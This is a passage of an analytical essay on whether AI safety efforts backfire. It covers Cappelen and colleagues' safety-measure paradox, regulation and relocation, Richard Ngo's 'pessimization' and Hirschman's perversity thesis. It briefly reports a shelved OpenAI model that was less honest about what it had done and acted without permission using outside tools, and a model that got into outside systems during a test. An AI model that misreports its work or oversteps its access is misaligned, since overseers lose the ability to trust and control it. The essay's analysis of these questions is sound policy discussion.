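3. *Comparison:* with safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. *Common decency:* we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

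Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which reasoning that seems sound leads to the very implausible conclusion that we should not adopt the safety measures. In their argument, the safety measure works, and the harm comes from the extra time it gives AI to grow more powerful. The worry about seat belts, by contrast, depended on people becoming careless.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Suppose that AI without safety measures would soon fail and kill 100,000 people, while AI with them would fail later and kill a million. If failure is certain either way, the measures lead to 900,000 more deaths. But if they reduce the chance of the later failure to 5%, the expected number of deaths is 50,000, half as many as without them. The measures reduce expected deaths whenever that chance is below 10%.

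Cappelen and colleagues call people who reject this premise optimists. An optimist thinks safety can improve faster than the danger grows. If the risk of disaster is 10% in the first year and halves every year, the chance that a disaster ever happens is about 19%. If the risk stays at 10% a year, a disaster is practically certain eventually.

The paper gives three reasons to doubt that the risk will keep falling:

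- *Bottlenecks:* safety depends on programmers, regulators and physical devices, all of which are fallible.
- *The perfection barrier:* each further improvement is harder than the last, as it is harder to hit the centre of a dartboard than the board, while causing damage requires no precision.
- *Fluctuation:* even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the balance will sometimes tip the wrong way, and later lapses will be worse.

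These are good reasons to expect some risk to remain, but they do not make failure certain within any particular period. If bottlenecks kept the risk at 1% a year, disaster would still be practically certain eventually, but it would take 100 years on average, and people could use that time to change course.

Cappelen and colleagues list a decision not to build extremely powerful AI among the replies that deserve more study, and say that their argument might support a ban on some kinds of AI research or restrictions on hardware. A critic who opposes safety measures because they let AI grow more powerful therefore has a reason to support a pause, which conflicts with the overhang argument against pauses.

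The second premise, that failures of more powerful AI will be worse, seems reasonable on average. People who favour mitigation reply that we can limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that it is much easier to make a ripple in a pond than to undo one, and that nobody can bring back the dead. They add that mitigation might make the timing of failures more variable, which would be harmful if damage grows at an increasing rate the later a failure comes. Suppose the damage is the square of the number of years before failure. A failure in year 5 then does 25 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 1 or year 9 has the same average date but does 41 units on average.

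They do accept one kind of mitigation. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall, so they might be a good idea even though she would fall from a greater height. Many AI safety measures could be like this. A system that monitors an AI and can shut it down makes people more willing to use the AI, but also limits what the AI can do when something goes wrong.

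Other replies accept that the first failure will be worse but say that this is the wrong thing to measure. Cappelen and colleagues call these replies holism and discuss three:

- *We learn from failures.* A serious failure might teach people enough to prevent later ones. They answer that if chalk is a bad idea for one climb, it is a bad idea for every climb.
- *The benefits may be worth it.* AI might cure diseases before it fails. They answer that it might also create new ones, and that nobody can confidently predict the balance.
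- *The worst may happen anyway.* Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, but we should obviously still save it. They agree, but say we can't be sure that an AI catastrophe is coming whatever we do.

The village example shows that the size of the first disaster can be a poor guide to the total harm. People can also learn from failures that kill nobody, which weakens the answer about learning. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its controls after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Monitoring that detects such incidents is a safety measure that lets developers learn without waiting for a disaster.

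Few people would reject the fourth premise, though it has exceptions, such as keeping a promise. The argument's main weakness is the assumption that safety measures can only postpone a disaster. It is still a fair warning about measures that do only that.

Cappelen and colleagues' conclusion is about how harmful AI will be, not how soon it will come. But they also suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding and progress faster. Critics say RLHF sped up AI in the same way, and both claims need the same kind of evidence.

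### Whether rules drive development abroad

Another common objection is that if one country restricts AI, the work will go to countries with weaker rules. A company might move, or stay and fall behind a foreign rival. Americans who make this argument usually have China in mind.

A rule that delays American companies does not by itself make AI arrive sooner, whether or not a foreign rival overtakes them. Suppose the rule delays them by 12 months. If the nearest rival is 6 months behind, it reaches a given capability first, 6 months later than the American companies would have without the rule. If the rival is 18 months behind, the American companies still get there first, 12 months late. The rule would speed AI up only if it made the rival work faster.

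The objection is better understood as a claim that AI would be less safe. Even then, the critic has to show that the rival is more careless and that its carelessness matters more than the extra months of preparation. This could well be true if the delay is short and the rival has few safeguards.

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 that leading developers moved to escape safety rules, and some evidence that they adapted. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Moving would not have freed it from the European rules, which apply to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever it is based. In September OpenAI also said it would push for compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. If countries agreed on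 such approaches, developers would have fewer places to move to.

This evidence is limited. The California law is easy for a company as rich as OpenAI to follow, so OpenAI's willingness to comply does not show how it would respond to a rule that delayed it by a year. The evidence also doesn't cover smaller companies, or people who decided not to start a company in Europe. And a company may support international rules in public because it does not expect them soon.

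### The model OpenAI shelved

AI companies' own safety standards are better evidence of what a strict requirement does. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model OpenAI decided not to release was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zeff describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer abandoning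 a release over safety. OpenAI said it would work instead on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

The delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. On a test of professional tasks, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). If the new model replaced the shelved one, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a better top model. OpenAI kept releasing other models in the meantime, including the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra (Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*).

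So a safety requirement can stop a company from selling a finished product, which counts against the futility thesis, at least for that product. The case also shows no sign of the jump that the overhang argument predicts. Early testers complained that GPT-6.2 Astra got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing its work. One of them, the business professor Ethan Mollick, thought it was the first leading OpenAI release since GPT-4.5 that didn't show clear progress. But a delay of a few weeks is much too short to test what would happen after a pause of several years.

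The decision's effect on the pace of AI as a whole is harder to judge. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when GPT-6.2 Astra would have come out if the company had released GPT-6.1 Astra. The safety work may have delayed GPT-6.2 Astra, or OpenAI may have dropped one product and kept to its schedule for the next. Competitors were also close, so customers who did not want to wait for OpenAI could go to another American company. In mid-November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a widely used index of overall ability, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026).

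A cancelled release also does not necessarily slow research, because the developer can still use the model in its own work. Stopping a training run is more likely to slow research. eWeek reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run when it tightened its controls in August. The pause is better evidence than a cancelled release that safety concerns can slow AI development as well as sales, although it again involves only one company, and its rivals could keep training.

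OpenAI imposed these requirements on itself, so it can relax them. In April 2025 it said that if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune (2025)). By September 2026 Altman and Amodei had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to a photo caption in The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A law that applied to every developer would give each less reason to lower its standards when a competitor did.

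## Whether movements tend to produce the opposite of what they want

Richard Ngo thinks AI safety is one case of a general tendency for movements to bring about the reverse of their stated goals. He calls this tendency pessimization, the opposite of optimization. In a comment under the preceding part of *What just happened?*, he explained that he means pressure in the wrong direction, not necessarily the worst possible outcome. If movements do tend to backfire, that would be a reason to expect AI safety efforts to backfire too, even where the evidence about AI itself is thin.

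Earlier critics of reform also turned single cases into general laws. Hirschman notes that Burke predicted how one revolution would end. The German economist Adam Müller later took thirty years of French history as proof that people who break their chains without religion sink into deeper slavery. Herbert Spencer wrote in 1884 that "uninstructed legislators" had continually increased human suffering by trying to relieve it.

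Ngo's claim is more modest, because he thinks movements can avoid backfiring. But he too relies on examples, such as communism and environmentalism, that he picked because he thinks they went badly. One critic was baffled to find liberalism among them, since it had dominated half the world for at least half a century. To show a tendency, someone would have to list movements without regard to how they turned out and count how many backfired.

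### How a cause can defeat itself

Ngo describes two kinds of cases in which a movement contributes to its own defeat. These interest him more than cases where an enemy hurts the movement on purpose.

One way a movement can produce the opposite of what it wants is by helping people with other goals. Some scientists want to stop anyone from creating "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, because it might destroy the world. Their campaign may give somebody the idea of creating it. Similarly, technology for deflecting asteroids could help somebody steer one into a city. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an asteroid has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting a city this century, and that the technology would remove this danger. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody uses the technology to steer an asteroid into a city, it makes a strike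 ten times as likely.

Ngo thinks this happens most easily when a movement has no good proposals for what its audience should do. He says early safety advocates made people aware of AGI but gave them little to do about it, so much of that awareness led people to found AI companies.

In the second kind, the movement itself works against its aim. Ngo suggests that a coalition may come to fear success because its members' standing depends on the problem continuing. A solution from outside would then threaten that standing, which is how he explains environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power. People may also gain status inside a group by flouting its values, because it shows they are powerful enough to get away with it. These guesses about motives are hard to check, because an environmentalist who opposes nuclear power out of fear of accidents behaves just like one who secretly fears that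 it would work.

For AI safety, *What just happened?* relies on two other mechanisms. One is rationalization. The future could go in so many ways that a researcher can nearly always imagine one in which the exciting, well-paid job helps. Ngo compares this to a fund manager who says the market is in a bubble but promises to sell your shares before it bursts. But in both cases other people are making the same calculation, and together they make the bubble bigger.

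The other mechanism is deference to powerful people. Ngo remembers Sam Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would make AI safer by reducing the overhang of spare computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would create more computing power. Ngo was shocked, and concluded that he had been avoiding the thought that Altman might not mean what he said. He also found that he had once downvoted a post about the community's reluctance to criticize AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI.

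Opportunists are another danger. Ngo admires the campaign to pause AI, but he can easily imagine politicians passing a "Pause AI" law that in practice lets only the president's favourite company continue.

### Ordinary failure

An October 2025 reply on LessWrong, *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, offers more ordinary explanations. Activists go where the problem is and where their opponents are strong, so if they lose, outsiders see activists near a bad outcome, much as they see fire engines near burning buildings. Activists also make mistakes, and in some fields one large mistake can wipe out years of good work. Any popular cause also attracts people who want to use it for their own ends, such as residents who cite the environment to oppose construction next door.

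The reply gives the example of a group trying to stop an energy company from building an oil refinery on a wetland. The group could recruit people who worry about carbon emissions, people who care about wildlife, people who love the countryside, neighbours who dislike noise, and people who hate all big companies. It doesn't know how many of them it needs, so it may recruit them all. Later a solar company wants to build on farmland, and the people who love the countryside object. If the group opposes its countryside allies, it may lose support it needs to protect the next wetland. If it gives in to them, environmentalists will have blocked clean energy. This looks like one of Ngo's perverse cases, although nobody in the example fears success.

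The reply also accuses Ngo of comparing real movements with an imaginary one that makes no mistakes. If a movement disbanded, another would probably take up its cause, and might do better or worse. The reply gives rough verdicts on three of Ngo's examples:

| Movement | What went wrong | Compared with a likely replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The Bolsheviks | They misunderstood economics and power, and Stalin exploited their ideology | Probably worse than the average revolution |
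| Environmentalists | They opposed nuclear power, and people who opposed any local building used their arguments | Unclear |
| AI safety advocates | Many people heard that AI would be huge and missed the warning | Well above average |

The last verdict depends on a guess that the replacement would have been a community of enthusiastic futurists who hardly noticed the danger. The guess is plausible, given that Yudkowsky himself began as an enthusiast.

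Whether to compare a movement with its likely replacement depends on the question. To judge whether the movement made things worse, one should compare what happened with what would have happened without it, including what others would have done in its place. To decide what it should do next, one should compare its present course with the best one open to it. A commenter called Lukas made a similar distinction in the discussion of *What just happened?*. Some effective altruists work on risks to the distant future instead of animal welfare. Animals might be better off if those people had all chosen animal welfare, but that doesn't mean effective altruism has harmed animals.

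There are simpler explanations for why AI safety efforts might have sped up AI. A commenter on the preceding part of *What just happened?* suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while models were weak. A community that worked equally hard on both would then have advanced capabilities further, even if everyone in it reasoned well. The commenter also thought that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. In that case, the community may have had no realistic way to do much better.

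*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* argues that safety advocates may have lacked power rather than misused it. It lists six struggles at OpenAI, including Amodei's departure and the failed attempt to fire Altman, and counts only two as victories for safety. One of these, preventing OpenAI from becoming an ordinary profit-making company, took pressure from former employees, Nobel laureates and two state attorneys general.

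An agreement among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to slow down might not have been enough either. In July 2024, Meta's best open model was one point behind Anthropic's on an index of capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. A year later, a model from Musk's xAI had caught up with OpenAI's o3. These comparisons make it doubtful that the three companies could have stopped the race by then, but don't rule out that they could have avoided starting it.

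### Ngo's concession

The reply also raises the concern that the word "pessimization" can be used against anyone who tries something difficult and fails, while people who never tried can congratulate themselves on having done no harm. Having a name for the failure may also discourage people from asking what caused it. As an example, the reply cites Ngo's use of the idea on Twitter in an argument about Western support for Hamas. Ngo stood by his main point but said he should have phrased it more carefully.

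He accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that the concept seemed dangerous and could demoralize people, and said he would rather hear people tell each other to be virtuous than to stop pessimizing. One of his main research goals was to describe the mechanisms more formally and precisely, and he said that if he failed, "that should count as a significant strike against the concept".

The concept doesn't yet meet that standard. The 2026 essay is precise about people and dates, but it attributes pessimization in AI safety to rationalization and deference, whereas Ngo attributed it in environmentalism mainly to fear of success. If each movement needs its own explanation, the critic seems right that "pessimization" is one name for several ordinary failures.

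After reading Ngo's answer, the critic suggested that the idea is better understood as a prediction that something like virtue ethics will solve most of these problems. If one remedy works for all of them, they probably have something in common. Researchers could test a version of this by checking whether organizations that protect internal critics defeat their own aims less often than similar organizations that don't. Neither Ngo nor his critic offers such a comparison.

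### A verdict without a baseline

In *What just happened?*, Ngo says he is not confident that accelerating AI has been bad for the world, because he can't reliably reason about consequences on that scale. But he is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals "can't be trusted with great power", and neither can communities that fail to hold them accountable. He concludes that the alignment community has lost any moral right to seek power on altruistic grounds.

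Taken literally, Ngo's conclusion does not follow. It is sensible not to give power to people who reliably achieve the opposite of what they intend, but this applies to alignment researchers only if they have done so. If their goal was to make disaster less likely, Ngo's own uncertainty leaves open whether they made it more likely. His case is stronger if their goal was to advance alignment faster than capabilities, since capabilities have plainly advanced faster. But that judgment also depends on the baseline, and if nobody can establish one reliably, nobody can say that these researchers achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

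Lukas similarly objected that the people Ngo criticizes mostly agreed that acceleration was bad in itself, but thought other benefits outweighed it. Lukas argued that to show they were wrong by their own standards, Ngo would need to say how large the harm was. Ngo replied that his main charge was that the community had produced a "discrediting amount of rationalizations" for work that drove much of the progress in capabilities, and had failed to challenge even obvious cases. This charge, he said, was not about the amount of harm.

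This is a different and better argument. A judge who owns shares in a company should not try a case against it, even if nobody has proved that the judge would reach the wrong verdict. Similarly, people can stop trusting a researcher's reasoning without knowing whether it led to good or bad results.

The argument still needs evidence that the reasoning was distorted. Lukas described two ways to get it. One is to show that any honest accounting would have come out against the work, which depends on how large the harm was. Ngo admitted that he couldn't show this. The other is to show that the arguments were so poor, or changed so conveniently, that rationalization is the best explanation. Altman's case for using up spare computing power fits this description, if Ngo remembers it correctly, because it is hard to reconcile with a plan to build more chip factories. Christiano's failure to mention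 ChatGPT in his defence of RLHF is weaker evidence, and Lukas was not persuaded that Christiano had been rationalizing.

A group of people can also favour the same conclusion without deceiving themselves. Suppose that 1,000 people honestly estimate whether they would do more good than harm by joining an AI company. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and the 200 most optimistic people join. Anyone who interviews the company's safety staff will meet 200 people who think their work helps, even though none of them has rationalized anything. A commenter made the related point that competitive fields tend to promote people who seek power, so leaders' conduct is a poor guide to everyone else's motives.

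This weakens the accusation, but the 200 are still too optimistic on average. Outsiders should therefore discount what they say about the value of their work, which doesn't require calling anyone dishonest.

Ngo goes further, proposing that the community treat any appeal to counterfactuals that are very hard to evaluate as rationalization by default, unless the person has already shown a lot of integrity. Lukas thought this would demand too much conformity and rule out too many good strategies. The rule also casts doubt on Ngo's own advice that alignment researchers find a better strategy or "go sit on a beach somewhere". That advice is good only if the world would be better off without their present work, which is the kind of claim he wants people to distrust.

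Another commenter thought Ngo was moving between the modest claim that safety researchers don't understand their own motives and the bold claim that most current safety work won't help in the long run, so they should do something very different. The commenter pointed out that the modest claim supports the milder advice that researchers can go on seeking influence if they want to, but should admit it and not justify it as safety.

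The case for outside scrutiny is therefore strong. Alignment researchers shouldn't be the only judges of their own record, and people who fund or join them can reasonably ask for public explanations. It is much less clear that alignment researchers should have less power, because someone else would have it instead. Ngo himself believes they think about their effect on the world more seriously than any other community of similar size, and that local incentives steer almost everyone who works on capabilities.

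### Integrity and who gets credit for it

Ngo blames distorted reasoning, so his remedy is personal integrity. He wants people to act as though they were choosing for many others, to state publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and to say so when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. If Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to advance capabilities, Ngo argues, employees and outsiders could have responded when Anthropic began advancing them. Ngo wrote in August 2026 that no employee had publicly resigned over the change. He also thinks people who want to improve the world must sometimes give up money, prestige or power. In his view, MIRI did this when it decided to keep its research private by default.

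Jan Kulveit, of the Prague group that kept its ideas for improving language models to itself, pointed out that people admire Daniel Kokotajlo for leaving OpenAI and speaking out, but someone with even more integrity and foresight might never have joined, and hardly anyone would have heard of them. Kulveit doubts that most people can keep making such sacrifices, because their beliefs gradually shift until the rewarding choice seems harmless or even helpful, and more intelligent people only find cleverer justifications for it.

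Ngo acknowledged that his own money and prestige came partly from OpenAI, and said this should make people more sceptical of him and his advice. Another commenter suspected that Ngo's criticism of the field had earned him more respect than his job at OpenAI had, and that he too might be following incentives. He may be, but that doesn't affect whether his criticism is correct.

People can rationalize about virtues as well as consequences. A commenter on the preceding part noted that some people take honesty to mean never lying, while others take it to mean always giving an accurate impression of the important facts, so anyone can adopt whichever is more convenient. The reply was that changing a virtue is awkward once a community has settled on it. But evidence about consequences changes constantly, so a self-serving change of mind can easily pass for an honest one.

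This is a good reason to commit in advance, but a written, dated rule serves the same purpose as a commitment to a virtue. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not prevent the company from retreating from part of it in 2026, but outsiders could see the retreat because they had the earlier version.

### Law 200 and the habit of seeing failure

In 1936 Colombia passed Law 200, a land reform meant to turn tenants into owners and to improve rural life in other ways. According to most local accounts, it did the reverse. Landowners supposedly responded by evicting their tenants, who became landless labourers.

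Hirschman investigated the law for *Journeys Toward Progress* (1963), a book about long-running policy problems in Latin America. He grew suspicious because both conservatives and radicals repeated the story so automatically, in histories, newspaper articles and political speeches. After researching the historical record, he was certain that critics had defamed the law and that it had accomplished a variety of useful things.

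The usual story left out the movement's accomplishments. If both the accomplishments and the evictions were real, the evictions may have only partly offset the gains.

Conservatives and radicals both accepted the story, though they agreed on little else. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because each side had its own reason to like the story. Conservatives could take it to show that the state should leave land alone, while radicals could take it to show that mild reform was useless and only something more drastic would work. The same applies to people who accuse AI safety of backfiring, who are just as varied and can each use the accusation for a different purpose.

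Hirschman thought that Latin American historians and policy analysts had a deep-rooted tendency to see failure, and he coined the word "fracasomania" for it, from the Spanish *fracaso* (failure). By 1988 he thought this was too narrow an explanation for the appeal of the perversity thesis, because it also attracted people without this tendency, including the reactionaries he was then studying.

The original idea may still apply to reformers who condemn their own movement. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes the preceding part, in which Ngo wrote that the alignment community was "doing very badly at learning from the past decade". He also thinks whatever went better than expected was mostly luck. Someone who blames the movement for every failure and attributes every success to luck will conclude that the movement failed, whatever its record.

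In other respects the word doesn't fit him. The Colombian commentators repeated a story without checking it, whereas Ngo named the people and projects involved. He also withdrew one claim and softened another when commenters produced new evidence, and he praised some of the work, including Anthropic's early attempts to understand what happens inside a model. Ngo has examined the record in detail, but he hasn't added up the accomplishments as Hirschman did for Law 200, because he doesn't believe anyone can.

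False stories of failure can do harm. Hirschman thought that the writers who disparaged democracy before the First World War had arguably helped to destroy it in Italy and Germany, which would make their warnings self-fulfilling. If careful people leave AI safety because they believe it always backfires, less careful people may replace them, and the field may then do as badly as its critics said.

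### Imminent danger

Hirschman listed progressive arguments that are open to abuse, including the claim that disaster is imminent unless we act now. People worried about AI have used this claim to support opposite policies. Some conclude that everyone must stop building more powerful systems, and others that careful people must build them first because somebody is going to. Ngo calls the second line of thought "jumping down the slippery slope": people think an outcome is so inevitable that their own contribution hardly matters, and so they become a major force behind it.

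Past forecasts give some reason for caution. Ngo recalls that in 2019 Jan Leike gave DeepMind's safety team a talk arguing that AGI was about six years away. By Ngo's account, Leike and Amodei both expected AGI before August 2026. They were wrong about the date, but closer to the truth about the speed of progress than almost anyone else. A forecast like this can justify preparing without justifying actions that make sense only if the date is right.

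Urgency also makes careful checking seem optional. Ngo suspects that for many people in the field, the first step towards thinking clearly is to panic less about how soon AGI will arrive. The warnings can still be right, as when OpenAI's models escaped from a test in 2026.

Hirschman joked that his work might serve as a textbook of "reaction for beginners", but people can also use his labels to dismiss an argument without answering it. Chater and Loewenstein accused Sunstein of doing this. When Karpathy warned that OpenAI's published research might mainly help Google, OpenAI could have replied, correctly, that people had been making such arguments since Burke, but Google could still have copied the research.

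### The risks of acting and of not acting

Near the end of *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, Hirschman argues that both action and inaction are dangerous, so people should assess the risks of each and guard against them as far as possible. He adds that they can never know the harmful consequences of either with certainty, and that when somebody forecasts a disaster, the worst doesn't always happen. He also hoped that reformers who knew the standard objections would take more care to prevent perverse effects.

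This advice is useful in disagreements about pausing AI development. Ngo quotes Carl Shulman, an early writer on AI risk, who argues that a pause will do more good later, and that pausing too soon, especially voluntarily, may use up the chance to pause when it matters more. Ngo is sceptical of such arguments. Shulman is right that acting now is risky, but waiting is risky too, because companies may be harder to stop once they are richer and their models are more capable. A case for either policy has to address both risks.

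Warnings can also backfire. A commenter on the preceding part asked how far advocates should go to avoid helping the race, and whether they should stop talking about superintelligence in public or even dismiss it as hype to try to burst the investment bubble. Another commenter answered that a five-year-old would know what to do: say true things, don't hide your views and don't accelerate capabilities. These rules forbid calling AI hype if you believe it is dangerous. But they can conflict, because a true warning about something like mirror life can give somebody the idea of building it.

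Advocates who stay silent avoid the risk that their warnings will speed up AI, but they leave the public and governments less prepared. If they speak, they can reduce that risk by asking for something specific. Legislators who hear only that AI will be enormously powerful may decide that their country must have it first. If they also hear a proposal that companies should report serious incidents within 15 days, they have another way to respond.
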